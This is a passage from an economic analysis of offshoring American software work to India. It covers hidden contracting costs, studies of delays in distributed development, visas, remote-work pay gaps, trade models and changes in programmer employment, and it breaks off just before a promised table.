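The American cost in the comparison depends on who would otherwise do the work. A programmer earning $70,000 a year costs about $49 an hour, assuming 2,000 hours of work a year and another 40% on top of the salary for benefits, office space and equipment. An outside contractor could cost $100 an hour, the American price that the business press usually compared with $20 in India.

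Overby asked managers and consultants what customers spent on top of the supplier's bill, and gave a range for each cost. The table applies her ranges to a 1,000-hour project with a quarter of the hours worked on site.

| Cost | Share of supplier's bill | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bill (750 hours in India, 250 on site) | – | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Choosing a supplier and first visits | 1–10% | $375 | $3,750 |
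| Handing over the work | 2–3% | $750 | $1,125 |
| Layoffs and their effect on remaining staff | 3–5% | $1,125 | $1,875 |
| Slower work, staff turnover and misunderstandings | 3–27% | $1,125 | $10,125 |
| Better specifications and testing | 1–10% | $375 | $3,750 |
| Managing the contract | 6–10% | $2,250 | $3,750 |
| Total | 16–65% extra | $43,500 | $61,875 |

Replacing contractors at $100 an hour would save between $38,000 and $56,500 on this project. Replacing employees at $49 an hour would save $5,500 at best and lose about $13,000 at worst. Whether the same Indian team saved a company money could therefore depend on whom it replaced. Overby's ranges are informed estimates, and few projects would have had the highest figure for every cost.

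Published estimates of the savings varied just as much. ADTmag's *Offshoring pays off but not as much as you think* (2005) quoted one professor who expected net savings of 15% to 30% and a Gartner analyst who expected 25% to 40%. In Computerworld New Zealand's *India Inc still going strong*, the head of technology at Clopay, an American door maker, put typical savings at 50% to 70%.

The number of supplier staff on site greatly affected the cost. In the example, they work a quarter of the hours but account for 46% of the supplier's bill. Zupnick thought a project would not pay unless 80% to 85% of the supplier's staff were in India. But customers found the work easier when more of the staff were nearby, and suppliers earned more from each person on site.

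### Written specifications and unwritten knowledge

A manager who sits near her programmers can describe a new feature in a few sentences and correct misunderstandings as they come up. With a team in India, somebody had to write the explanation down. At Barry-Wehmiller, a maker of packaging machinery, staff spent about 100 hours preparing specifications for every 1,000 hours of programming. At first the company saved on travel by only sending its specifications to India. Its technology chief, Craig Hergenroether, told Overby that this led to "silly mistakes" and that the company should have brought the Indian programmers over first.

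Many American companies were not used to writing things down so carefully. *Inside Outsourcing in India* (Overby, 2003) reported that Indian suppliers often held the top rating on the Capability Maturity Model, while the average American company was at the lowest level. A consultant told Overby that a supplier could work at most two levels above its customer. If the customer's methods were chaotic, the supplier had to send more people to the customer's offices, whose higher rates used up the savings. The shipping company DHL spent a year raising its American technology department from the first level to the second.

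Some knowledge was hard to put into a specification. Dossani and Kenney (2008), in *Implications of Globalization for Software Engineering*, argue that software written for one customer is harder to move than a packaged product, because the programmers often need to be near people whose knowledge nobody has written down. They cite an earlier study that attributed American companies' decision to move software work abroad about a decade later than computer manufacturing to the need for close contact with clients. Indian firms that tried to develop their own products in the 1980s had a related problem, because their home market was too small for them to learn what customers in particular industries needed.

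Distance also made it harder to catch a bad specification. Zupnick said that a good American programmer would tell him when a request made no sense, while Indian programmers tended to build what the client had asked for. He attributed this to culture, but a supplier paid to meet a specification has little reason to question it.

Mistakes of this kind had to be fixed, sometimes at American prices. Empowered Software Solutions, a 40-person company in Illinois, earned $500,000 in a year from repairing software written in India, according to *The Hidden Costs of IT Outsourcing* (2003). One web portal took five months to repair. Most of its pages were not connected, and some of its code was missing.

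Customers who stayed with Indian suppliers were much happier. In Forrester's *Offshore Vendors Provide Better Value For The Money*, 71% of surveyed clients rated their offshore supplier above American firms on quality, and 67% did so on timeliness. Surveys of current customers leave out companies that gave up, so these figures reflect what a well-run arrangement could achieve more than how the average attempt went.

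Handing over existing software was expensive because the customer paid two groups of workers while neither produced much. Indian programmers came to America for weeks or months, at American rates, to learn a system from the employees who ran it. Otis, the elevator company, spent $420,000 and four months transferring its applications to a team at Wipro. It recovered the money in about a year and then saved $1.4 million a year. A company that expected to change suppliers or abandon the software within a year or two had little to gain.

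### How long work took when sites shared it

Most of these accounts are managers' recollections. Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, measured delay from the records of two departments at Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. In one, about 145 people in Britain, Germany and India wrote software that handled telephone calls. In the other, about 90 people in the American Midwest and Ireland wrote software that monitored networks.

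Both departments used a system that logged every request to fix a fault or add a feature, including who opened it, who altered the code and when. For each change between July 1997 and July 1999, Herbsleb and Mockus measured the time from the first alteration of the code to the last. They counted a change as split if the people involved worked at more than one site.

| Department | Changes studied | Average time, one site | Average time, split between sites |
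|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany and India | 2,227 | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| American Midwest and Ireland | 4,974 | 7 days | 18 days |

Changes split between sites took about two and a half times as long as single-site changes in both departments. In a survey of 92 employees in the first department, respondents reported about two delays a month while waiting for information or a decision from their own site, and about two while waiting for another site. The local delays lasted 0.9 days on average and the distant ones 2.4 days.

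Herbsleb and Mockus concluded that distance slowed the work mainly by drawing in more people. Changes split between sites were not larger and did not affect more software modules, but they involved more people, and changes that involved more people took longer. When Herbsleb and Mockus compared changes that were alike in size, number of modules affected and number of people involved, splitting a change between sites no longer made a significant difference to how long it took. Because this comparison held the number of people equal, it removed most of the effect of distance.

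The survey may explain why more people became involved. In an average week, respondents dealt with 16 colleagues at their own site and about five at other sites. They had more trouble finding out whom to ask at the other site, and were less likely to hear useful news in casual conversation. They believed they helped distant colleagues as much as local ones, but that distant colleagues helped them less. But they reported no more disagreement about priorities between sites than within them.

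The delay cannot go straight into the cost table, because it measures calendar time, not paid hours. A programmer in Bangalore waiting for an answer from Germany can work on something else. The study is also observational, and managers may have split changes that were difficult in ways the records did not show. But the same pattern appeared in two departments with different products, people and countries.

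In an earlier case study of a project split between sites, Herbsleb and Grinter found that the hardest part was integration, when a team joins the separately written parts of a system. People at each site had made assumptions that people at the other sites did not know about, and there were no unplanned conversations to expose them.

### Studies that found smaller effects

Later researchers often found less harm. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality*, studied Windows Vista, which a few thousand Microsoft developers wrote in 59 buildings in Asia, Europe and North America. They compared program files written mostly in one place with those where at least a quarter of the changes came from elsewhere, out of several thousand files in total. The distributed files had about 10% more failures in the six months after release, but the difference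 became negligible after adjusting for the number of developers who worked on each file. The distributed files were not simpler or less important, so managers had not simply kept the difficult work in one place.

Bird and colleagues measured faults rather than speed, so their result does not contradict the delays at Lucent. Their adjustment for team size has the same problem, since distance may be one reason more developers worked on a file. But even the unadjusted difference in faults, 10%, is small compared with the delay Herbsleb and Mockus found.

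Bird and colleagues also describe several other studies:

- At IBM, researchers found almost no relation between the number of sites involved in a task and the time it took, in a project with five sites.
- Motorola's team in Bangalore wrote 165,000 lines of code for a mobile-phone system, with 0.5 faults per thousand lines. Two teams in Illinois had 0.8 and 1.3.
- In a study of 42 projects, those spread more widely had lower productivity and quality, but careful quality management removed much of the difference.

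Microsoft's developers worked for the same company and had used the same tools and procedures for years, and Bird and colleagues warn that buying software from another company is very different. The smaller effects therefore suggest that much of the difficulty of working across sites comes from how the work is organised. Motorola's managers reached a similar conclusion, advising companies to appoint people to liaise between sites and to give each site a whole component to look after from design to maintenance. Customers who bought only the coding from India instead separated it from the other stages.

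### Frequent releases and the pull of Silicon Valley

Traditionally, software teams went through the stages from requirements to testing once, which could take a year or more. After 2000, more teams adopted "agile" methods, releasing a small improvement every few weeks and seeing how people used it before deciding what to do next.

Frequent releases made each delay matter more. If a question to another continent takes 2.4 days to resolve, as in the Lucent survey, a team with a year to finish will hardly notice, but a team that releases every two weeks loses about a quarter of its ten working days. A detailed specification is also less useful when the team may change its plans before the specification is finished. Even before agile methods were common, researchers cited by Herbsleb and Mockus had found that informal conversation was most important in projects whose requirements kept changing.

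The time difference could help when the tasks were clear. RadioShack sent work to India at 4 p.m. and got it back at 10 the next morning, so quickly that its testers could not keep up. But a programmer in Bangalore who found a gap in the instructions usually had to wait for an answer until the American workday began.

In 2017 Forrester wrote that Indian suppliers' large offshore teams were good at building complex, reliable software at a reasonable pace, but that clients increasingly wanted simpler software that they could get quickly and change often. It expected Indian firms to have 30% to 35% of their work done near clients, a modest shift that would leave most of the work offshore.

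Proximity also helps to explain why software companies kept paying Silicon Valley's high salaries and rents. Herbsleb and Mockus cite research showing that engineers whose offices were 30 metres apart talked almost as rarely as engineers many miles apart. Casual conversation is therefore a reason to keep a team on one floor. To explain why companies rent offices near their competitors, economists usually point to nearby investors and the supply of experienced people, who can change employers without moving house. In her 1994 book *Regional Advantage*, Saxenian also argued that Silicon Valley's engineers carried ideas with them as they moved between companies. Indian offices could hire good programmers, but for many years they had fewer people to draw on who had already launched a successful product.

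This advantage was not permanent, and some advanced work did move. Dossani and Kenney report that Wipro did no contract research and development in software in the mid-1990s but had 14,000 people doing it by 2006, more than any other company in the world. Programming had already moved on a large scale. They estimate that Indians' share of the programmers working on American software rose from 3% in 1995 to over 30% in 2005.

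### Indian pay and staff turnover

Demand for Indian engineers pushed up their pay. Infosys planned to raise fixed salaries in India by 17% in 2004, although part of the increase only replaced variable pay. In 2007, according to Business Standard, the large Indian suppliers were raising pay by 12% to 16% for staff in India and by 3% to 6% for staff abroad, while raising their prices by only 2% to 5%.

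With pay rising 14% a year in India and 4% in America, the pay gap of 6.4 to 1 reported in Wired would shrink to 4 to 1 after five years and disappear after about 20. The consultancy A.T. Kearney, using its own methods, also expected the pay advantage to last another 20 years, although it found that the cost advantage of offshoring had declined in 2006 (Perelman, 2007, *Offshorings Cost Advantage Slips*).

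Average pay rose more slowly than these figures suggest, because suppliers kept hiring new graduates on starting salaries. According to Infosys' *Form 20-F* (2004), its annual report to American regulators, the company grew from about 3,800 employees to 23,800 in five years, so most of its staff were recent recruits. The pay rises did not lead to higher prices for its customers at first, and its average rate for work in India fell by 2.6% in the year to March 2004.

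Nine years later the price gap was still wide. Infosys' *Fact Sheet* (2013) shows that its staff spent 26% of their time working at clients' sites, and this work brought in 53.2% of revenue. An hour on site therefore earned about 3.2 times as much as an hour in India, up from about 2.6 times in early 2004. Some of the increase may reflect more consulting work on site or a weaker rupee.

Rapid growth also created a problem for customers by making it easy for programmers to leave for better offers. NASSCOM reported that some Indian suppliers lost as many as 35% of their staff in a year. At that rate, a customer would lose 58% of the original team within two years, along with everything the customer's staff had taught them. Infosys, which had its pick of recruits, lost about 10% a year. Overby put the extra cost of turnover at only 1% to 2% of a contract, which is low for a customer that relied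 on a few people who knew an old system well.

India also had fewer suitable recruits than graduates. The McKinsey Quarterly's *Ensuring India's offshoring future* warned that many graduates were unsuitable for this kind of work and that the most popular cities might run out of recruits. This limited how quickly companies could move work, even if they had solved the other problems.

### Staff on site, captive centres and visas

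Suppliers kept small teams at their clients' offices, which made it easier to work at a distance. Otis had first tried to save money by having its employees deal directly with the programmers in India. John Doucette, who ran technology at Otis at the time, came to think this was a mistake. Otis needed an analyst from the supplier in its own offices who understood the business and could turn its requests into instructions for the team in Bangalore. Doucette considered the analyst the most important person in the arrangement, and once sent an unsuitable candidate back to India after four hours.

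Many of these people needed American visas. In March 2004 about 3,200 of Infosys's staff in the United States held H-1B visas and about 700 held L-1 visas. The annual limit on new H-1B visas had just fallen from 195,000 to 65,000, and Infosys warned its investors that it might struggle to staff its American projects. Suppliers like Infosys needed visas to move work offshore, because each small team in America supplied work to a larger one in India.

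Other companies used H-1B visas to hire foreign engineers for their American offices. When they could not get enough visas, they could hire similar engineers abroad instead. The economist Britta Glennon tested this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, using the cut in the visa limit and later visa lotteries. She found that American multinationals that depended more on H-1B workers increased employment at their foreign subsidiaries, especially in India, China and Canada. She estimated that they hired about 0.4 people abroad for every visa they failed to get. The lotteries make her evidence stronger than a simple comparison between companies, because an employer's plans to expand abroad could not affect which applications were drawn.

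Captive centres avoided several of the costs of using a supplier. Staff who worked for one company for years could learn its systems, and the company didn't pay a supplier's profit on each hour. Overby reported that Indian suppliers charged about $20 an hour for people who cost them about $10. The workforce of captive centres in India has since grown to more than two million.

Otis saved more per person at its own centre in Pune than with its Wipro team. The centre saved $7 million a year with 70 employees, or $100,000 each, while the Wipro team saved $1.4 million with 20 people, or $70,000 each. But the centre had opened in 1995 and had had years to improve. A company that wanted its own centre also had to find staff, offices and managers in India before it saved anything, which made sense only if it had steady work for them. Suppliers suited small companies and one-off projects better.

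### Remote work since 2020

In 2020 the pandemic forced software teams that had shared an office to write down decisions, meet by video and keep their work in shared online systems, as offshore teams had done for years. Once a company had made these changes, adding a programmer in India required fewer new habits. The changes did not remove the time difference or help new staff learn what experienced colleagues knew.

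People in many countries compete for the same remote jobs on online freelance marketplaces, which makes these sites useful for testing how much distance still matters. In *The International Price of Remote Work*, Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues (2021) collected the profiles of about 100,000 workers on one of the largest, in three rounds between January 2019 and March 2021. In 87% of jobs, the worker and the employer were in different countries. Even so, Indian workers' hourly rates were on average a third of American ones. A worker's country explained more of the differences in pay than all the other recorded characteristics combined, including experience, test scores and occupation.

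In *U.S. Remote Workers in a Global Economy*, Ozimek examined more than two million hourly Upwork contracts from 2020 and 2021 and found that Americans earned about 80% more than other freelancers with similar experience and ratings in the same kind of work. Competition should have made the gap much smaller if employers regarded Indian and American freelancers as interchangeable. American clients were also 51% more likely to hire an American than a similar foreign freelancer who had asked for the same rate. National loyalty was not the only reason for favoring Americans, since clients outside the United States and Canada paid them 61% more.

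The premium was largest in sales and marketing, where knowledge of American customers is valuable, and smallest in engineering and in computing and networking. Distance therefore seems to protect American technical workers less than others. Brinatti and colleagues also found that when foreign competitors' rates changed by 10%, a worker's own rate changed by about 7%, so pay in other countries affects what Americans earn from remote work.

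Brinatti and colleagues conclude that freelancers' rates depend partly on what they could earn at home. When a country's currency fell against the dollar, its freelancers accepted somewhat lower dollar rates, although their skills had not changed. Part of the pay gap may therefore exist because Indian salaries are low, not because clients expect problems with distant freelancers.

Remote jobs on these platforms also did not always go abroad. Only a third of the grant-writing jobs that American employers offered went to people abroad, although all were remote. Ozimek's test of Blinder's scores had suggested the same difference between remote work and offshoring.

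Both studies end in 2021 and cover freelancers, whose jobs are often short and easy to describe, so they cannot show whether a software company now finds it cheaper to place a permanent team in Bangalore. Captive centres have added about 660,000 staff over the past five years, which suggests that many companies do. But India's supply of experienced engineers and managers also grew, and American visas remained scarce, so remote work can explain only part of this growth.

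In September 2025 President Trump raised the cost of bringing foreign staff to the United States by ordering employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The order was initially to last one year. Spread over a three-year visa, the fee is about $17 an hour, which would have added a quarter to the $69 an hour that Infosys charged for on-site work in 2004. Suppliers can respond by hiring more Americans or by doing more of the work in India. Glennon's results suggest that multinationals, at least, would expand abroad.

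Tax rules, however, favor developing software in the United States. American companies can deduct the cost of domestic development immediately, but must spread the deduction for foreign development over 15 years. In September 2025, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio proposed a 25% tax on payments to foreign companies for services that benefit American consumers. If that tax had applied to the Indian hours in the worked example, it would have added about $5,060 to the project's cost. That would have offset nearly all of the $5,500 that a company replacing its own employees could save at most.

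## Growing demand for software and its effect on American jobs

A company that saved money by sending work to India could charge less for its software, sell more and hire more people for the tasks it kept in America. Economists call this extra hiring the productivity effect. Whether it made up for the jobs that left depended on how much more software customers bought when the price fell. American software employment could also have grown because people found new uses for software.

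### The trading-tasks model

For centuries, countries mostly sold one another finished goods, because slow transport and communication made it hard for people in different places to share a job. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, argued that countries now increasingly trade tasks, with workers in several places each adding part of a product's value. Their model of this trade has three steps, which Wright (2013), in *Revisiting the Employment Impact of Offshoring*, sets out in detail:

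1. Rank the tasks in a job from the easiest to move abroad to the hardest.
2. Work out what each task would cost abroad. This is the foreign wage multiplied by two penalties, one that applies to every task (such as the price of communications) and one that is higher for tasks that are harder to do at a distance.
3. Do each task wherever it is cheaper. The cut-off is the task that costs the same in both places, and every easier task goes abroad.

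The table applies this to software, with invented numbers. Ten tasks take an hour each, and the Indian costs already include the penalties.

| Task | Cost in America | Cost in India |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $50 | $12 |
| Testing | $50 | $16 |
| Detailed design | $50 | $32 |
| Specification | $50 | $60 |
| Six other tasks | $50 each | More than $70 each |

The cut-off falls between detailed design and specification. The company sends three tasks to India for $60 and keeps seven at home for $350, so it pays $410 instead of $500.

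Suppose that better communications cut every Indian cost by 15%. Specification would still cost more in India, at $51, so it stays in America and no American loses work. But the three tasks already in India now cost $51 together instead of $60, and the company can lower its price by about 2%. If it then sells more software, it needs more Americans to do the seven tasks that remain in America.

A 25% cut would move specification to India too, because the cost of doing it there would fall to $45. The company would save another $20, including $15 on the three tasks it had already moved. The productivity effect is therefore weakest when offshoring begins, because the company has few tasks abroad on which to save.

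Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg assumed that everybody who loses a task finds other work, so in their model any gain for workers comes through higher pay instead of more jobs. In the published article, *Trading Tasks* (2008), they concluded that cheaper offshoring can benefit all groups of workers, including those whose tasks are easiest to move. But Wright explains that pay can also fall, depending on how many workers lose tasks, how large the savings are and how much of the world market the country supplies.

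### How much more software customers would have to buy

The company in the table sends 30% of its tasks abroad, where they cost on average 40% as much as in America. This reduces its total cost to 0.82 of the old level (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4). If it passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 18%.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before and buy 22% more software (1 ÷ 0.82). Each unit now needs 70% as much American work, so American employment falls to about 85% of its previous level (0.7 × 1.22). The next table gives the results for other elasticities.

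| Price elasticity of demand | Extra software sold | Change in American jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −30% |
| 0.5 | 10% | −23% |
| 1 | 22% | −15% |
| 1.8 | 43% | 0% |
| 3 | 81% | +27% |

American employment recovers fully only at an elasticity of about 1.8, when an 18% lower price leads customers to spend 17% more on software in total. The elasticity must be higher if the price also covers sales staff, offices and profit. If the ten tasks made up only 60% of the price, it would fall by about 11%, and the elasticity would have to be about 3.1. If the company kept the saving as profit, customers would have no reason to buy more.

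Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan, in *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, describe a case in which lower costs made a new product viable. Information Management Consultants, a Virginia company, considered writing software to help biotechnology firms use new research on the human genome. The project did not look profitable if Americans did all the work, but it became viable once the company's Indian subsidiary did most of the coding. It grew into a successful business that employed many people with doctorates on six-figure American salaries, and the company had six engineers in the United States for every one in India. This is a single success chosen to defend offshoring, so it does not show how often such cases occurred. Much of the work that went to India was maintenance of existing systems, and customers had little reason to buy more maintenance just because it was cheaper.

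### New uses for software

When software gets cheaper, people buy more of the software they already want. New uses for software add customers at every price, and can raise American employment even when the price elasticity of demand is well below 1.8.

Several such uses spread after 2000. Shops, banks and newspapers moved more of their business onto websites, and they needed programmers to maintain and change these sites long after the first version was finished. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power by the hour, which let start-ups offer software to the public without buying servers. After Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and opened its App Store in 2008, companies that had needed only a website wanted phone apps as well.

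Apple says it is responsible for 2 million American jobs, according to *Do multinational firms export jobs?* (Oldenski, 2019), a review of the research. The total includes 80,000 Apple employees, 450,000 people at suppliers and 1.53 million jobs the company attributes to the App Store. Apple has an interest in a high number, and many of those people would have had other jobs without the App Store. The count also includes people who don't write software. But even if only a tenth of the App Store jobs were new, they would still outnumber the 99,000 programming jobs that American employers cut between 2000 and 2003.

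Makers of ordinary goods also needed more software. In 2016 Ford announced that it would move all its American small-car production to Mexico. Around the same time, it promised to invest $4.5 billion in battery-powered models over four years and repeated its plan for a self-driving car. Oldenski argues that moving the older work freed money for the new work, most of which Ford would do in the United States. Only part of the new work is software, but self-driving cars created software engineering jobs that did not exist when car companies were buying payroll software.

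Offshoring the production of computer hardware also increased the demand for software, because cheaper computers gave more people and businesses a reason to buy programs. Bhagwati and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Catherine Mann that worldwide production had made computer and communications hardware 10% to 30% cheaper than it would otherwise have been. Using the middle of that range, she calculated that cheaper hardware had added about 0.3 percentage points a year to American economic growth between 1995 and 2002. Factory workers who lost their jobs did not necessarily get the new software jobs.

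The timing suggests that new uses for software did more to increase American jobs than the lower price of Indian coding did. The United States had slightly fewer programmers and developers in 2007 than in 2000, even though Indian suppliers grew quickly over that period. The number of American programmers and developers then rose 58% by 2019, as cloud computing and smartphones spread. The timing is not conclusive, because the dot-com bust held down employment in the earlier period and the benefits of cheaper production may have taken years to appear.

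### Evidence from companies

Companies that expand abroad usually expand at home as well. Oldenski reports that 1,345 American multinationals increased their foreign workforce between 2009 and 2014, and 72% of them also increased their American workforce. Of the 908 that reduced their foreign workforce, 58% increased their American workforce. The gap was wider in services (74% against 55%) than in manufacturing.

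These counts do not show that hiring abroad created jobs in America, because successful companies tend to grow everywhere. They also include 371 companies that grew abroad while shrinking at home.

Hines, Desai and Foley (2009), in *Domestic Effects of the Foreign Activities of U.S. Multinationals*, dealt with this problem by using economic growth in the countries where American manufacturers had invested. If Ireland's economy grows quickly, a company with a subsidiary there is likely to expand it, whether or not business is good at home. Foreign expansion caused by such growth was still accompanied by growth at home. When foreign pay rose by 10%, domestic pay rose by 3.7%.

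This is good evidence that foreign growth can help a company's American staff, but it mostly concerns subsidiaries that sell to local customers. According to figures cited by Mankiw and Swagel, American multinationals' foreign operations sent only 11% of their output to the United States. An American bank's programming office in Bangalore instead serves its parent company, so its growth depends little on whether Indians are getting richer.

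Oldenski, with Brian Kovak and Nicholas Sly, used tax treaties between the United States and other countries to estimate how hiring abroad affects American employment. A new treaty makes it cheaper to operate in the other country, and individual companies do not control when governments sign one. When a treaty led companies to increase employment at their foreign subsidiaries by 10%, employment at the American parents rose by 1.8%. But employment across the American industry rose by only 0.14%, because job losses at other companies offset most of the multinationals' gains. A study that follows only the companies doing the offshoring would miss these losses.

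The effect also depends on who does the foreign work. Mankiw and Swagel describe a 2003 study of American multinationals, in which Gordon Hanson, Raymond Mataloni and Matthew Slaughter found that higher sales by foreign subsidiaries increased the parents' demand for American workers. Cheaper skilled workers abroad also raised that demand, while cheaper low-skilled workers reduced it. Other economists have cited the same study as evidence that foreign jobs replace a small number of American ones. The study does not show that skilled Indian programmers helped American employment, because it covered multinationals in general, and an Indian graduate doing routine coding could be highly educated and still do the same work as an American programmer.

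Research reviewed by Oldenski suggests that a company's foreign jobs tend to support its American ones when the foreign staff do different work from the American staff, rather than much the same work. A software company that designs in California and codes in Bangalore may therefore gain American jobs overall, even though its American coders lose theirs.

Wright used the trading-tasks model to measure job losses and job gains separately. He studied 464 American manufacturing industries from 2001 to 2007 and defined offshoring as the share of an industry's parts and materials that came from abroad. Technological change could affect both imports and jobs, so he focused on imports from China, which joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. He used China's position in each industry before then to predict where its exports would grow.

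Each percentage-point increase in offshoring directly reduced production workers' hours by 0.29%. Offshoring also made industries more productive, and their output rose by 1.01%. The extra output created enough work to offset 69% of the lost hours. Offshoring still eliminated about 69,000 production jobs overall, or 6% of the 1.2 million lost in those years. The direct losses and the gains in output were larger in industries with many routine tasks that needed little personal contact.

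Offshoring raised employment of managers, engineers and other non-production staff by about 0.75%. Wright concludes that total manufacturing employment rose by 2.6%, but his other figures do not support this. The 69,000 production jobs lost were 0.6% of the 11 million total, and production workers made up 71% of the workforce. With a 0.75% gain for everybody else, total employment fell by about 0.2%. The productivity effect was large, but it did not quite replace the jobs lost in these industries. A simpler version of Wright's calculation shows no significant direct loss, so even this result depends on the method.

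The studies by Wright and by Hines and colleagues cover only manufacturing, and the others do not look at software separately. They also mostly follow subsidiaries or imported parts, while much of the software work went to independent Indian suppliers. Oldenski expects a similar productivity effect when an American company buys from a supplier, since the saving can still pay for American staff. However, Mankiw and Swagel report that between 1989 and 1999, American multinationals in computer and data-processing services added jobs at home more slowly than the sector as a whole.

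### Samuelson's argument and the reply

All of this evidence concerns American companies that use foreign workers. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, asked what happens when another country becomes better at the work that America exports. He showed that the improvement could leave Americans permanently poorer, even with free trade and full employment.

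In Samuelson's example, America has 100 workers, China has 1,000, and both countries can make two goods. Americans are 40 times as productive as the Chinese at making good 1 and 2.5 times as productive at making good 2. Without trade, each country makes both goods. With trade, America makes only good 1, China makes only good 2, and both countries' incomes double. The table, calculated from the numbers in his article, gives income per head, which he measured by how much of the two goods people can consume.

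| Situation | America | China |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Free trade, after China becomes four times as productive in good 2, its own export | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Free trade, after China instead becomes 16 times as productive in good 1, America's export | 0.5 | 0.20 |

If China gets better at making its own export, Americans gain because their imports become cheaper. If it instead gets better at making good 1, America's export, both countries can make four units of good 1 with the labour needed for one unit of good 2. Neither country then gains by trading, so America makes both goods for itself and loses everything it had gained from trade.

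Mankiw and Swagel pointed out that the loss here comes from a fall in trade, but the appendix to Samuelson's article has an example in which the loss does not come from such a fall. The example adds a third good that both countries make at first. When China doubles its productivity in that good, America stops making it and imports all it needs. Trade in the good increases, but American income falls by about 21%. This is closer to what programmers feared, although in the model the displaced workers all find other work and the whole country's income falls.

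Samuelson gave the example of bank call-centre work moving from South Dakota to Bombay. He disputed the claim that America's winners must gain more from trade than its losers lose. He did not recommend tariffs, which he thought would often do a country more harm than the foreign progress they were meant to counter.

Bhagwati and colleagues agreed that such a loss was possible, and traced the idea to articles the economist Harry Johnson published in the 1950s. They argued that Samuelson's case differed from what was happening between America and India. The internet let Americans buy services from abroad that had previously required buyer and seller to be in the same place, which generally helps a country in the same way as cheaper shipping. If India then trained more programmers, the services America was already buying would become cheaper still, as in the third row of the table. Americans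 would lose only if Indian progress sufficiently lowered the prices of American exports.

They thought this unlikely because Indian growth would remain concentrated in simpler services for some time. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, had warned that India and China would soon have 300 million highly skilled workers, a prediction they said "almost borders on the ludicrous". If India did reach American skill levels, they expected the two countries to sell each other different kinds of advanced services, as rich countries already do with manufactured goods.

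India did more than the simple work predicted for it, as the growth of Wipro's research and development showed. But it did not take over the sale of finished software, where American companies were strongest, and software products are still only a small part of its exports. Most of India's growth was therefore in services that American companies were already buying, as Bhagwati and colleagues had expected.

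Economists Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Jing Zhang later tested Samuelson's idea by simulating trade among 75 countries, as Timothy Taylor described in Conversable Economist's *Evidence on the Samuelson Conjecture* (2014). They compared what would happen if all Chinese industries improved at the same rate with what would happen if China became more like the most advanced economies. Most countries, including the United States, gained more in the second case. Many other countries already had strengths similar to China's, so becoming more advanced made China less like its average trading partner. The simulation suggests that a whole economy is unlikely to suffer the loss Samuelson described, but it does not test trade in software with India.

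### What would have happened without offshoring

American software employment grew after 2000. It might have grown more if companies had not sent work abroad, or less if higher costs had made some products unprofitable. Oldenski makes the same point about Apple, which might employ more Americans if it made its components in the United States, but might also never have become so successful.

The United States had 2.14 million full-time programmers and developers in 2019, 53% more than in 2000. This growth alone does not show whether offshoring created or eliminated American jobs, because the effect depends on the elasticity, which is uncertain. Suppose offshoring affected all software work as it affected the invented company in the elasticity example. With an elasticity of 1, there would have been about 2.51 million such jobs without offshoring, so offshoring reduced the total by about 367,000.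 With an elasticity of 3, there would have been only 1.68 million, so offshoring raised the total by about 454,000.

The larger estimate of the loss holds only if employers could have found another 367,000 qualified Americans. If they could not, part of the effect would have been higher pay for those already working, and some companies would have dropped projects they could not staff. The estimate also holds only if websites, phone apps and other new products would have spread as quickly had software cost more to make.

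## Which American workers lost and which gained

Whether offshoring raised or lowered the total number of American software jobs, the people who lost work were often not the people who got the new jobs. The six computing occupations in the table below gained about 154,000 jobs, or 9%, between 2001 and 2006, while employers cut more than 105,000 programming jobs. The counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers. *Now IT's Personal* (Tambe and Hitt, 2012) compared them with the 2009 version of Blinder's offshorability scores.

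| Occupation | Blinder's score | Jobs in 2001 | Jobs in 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 100 | 501,550 | 396,020 | −21% |
| Systems analysts | 92 | 448,270 | 446,460 | 0% |
| Database administrators | 75 | 104,250 | 109,840 | +5% |
| Software engineers, systems | 74 | 261,520 | 329,060 | +26% |
| Software engineers, applications | 74 | 361,690 | 472,520 | +31% |
| Network specialists | 50 | 126,060 | 203,710 | +62% |

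Among six computing occupations, the easier Blinder thought one was to move abroad, the worse it did. Six occupations are too few to prove a relation, and Ozimek found none among 414 occupations after 2007. But the pattern is what one would expect if companies were sending the most movable computing work to India.

### Why programmers shrank while developers grew

Offshoring can explain both changes. Companies could easily send coding from a finished specification to Bangalore, but the developers who wrote specifications usually had to stay near the users. Cheaper coding could also increase demand for those developers' work.

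Better tools can also explain both changes. Newer programming languages and ready-made components made it easier for developers to turn a detailed design into working code themselves. Companies also bought packaged software instead of writing their own. But tools spread gradually, so they explain the slow decline after 2003 better than the loss of nearly 100,000 American programming jobs between 2000 and 2003. AI came too late to explain most of the decline. Rogelberg (2025), in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted*, reported a 27.5% fall in the roughly two years after the release of ChatGPT, but the occupation had already lost more than a third of its jobs before that release.

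New job titles probably account for some of the later losses. Between 2003 and 2006 employers reported about 36,000 fewer programmers, while the household survey showed an increase, probably in part because employers were reclassifying people who still called themselves programmers. Between 2001 and 2006 employers added about 178,000 software engineers, more than the number of programming jobs lost. New titles could explain less than half of the earlier losses.

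Offshoring and the dot-com bust probably caused most of the decline in programmer jobs in the first three years, while changes in job titles and better tools contributed more after that. Employment totals cannot show the exact share due to each cause, because each cause lowers the number of programmers. Comparing companies helps more, since every company could buy better tools and change its job titles, but only some opened offices in India.

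### What happened at companies with offices in India

Tambe and Hitt made this comparison with two sets of online career profiles. One, from a professional networking site, showed which American companies had IT staff in India. The other, from a careers site, contained the 1995 to 2006 job histories of about 500,000 American IT workers, 10% to 15% of the total. They counted a job as easy to move if it scored at least 92 on Blinder's index, as programming and systems analysis did. The table shows the share of each group's American IT staff in such jobs.

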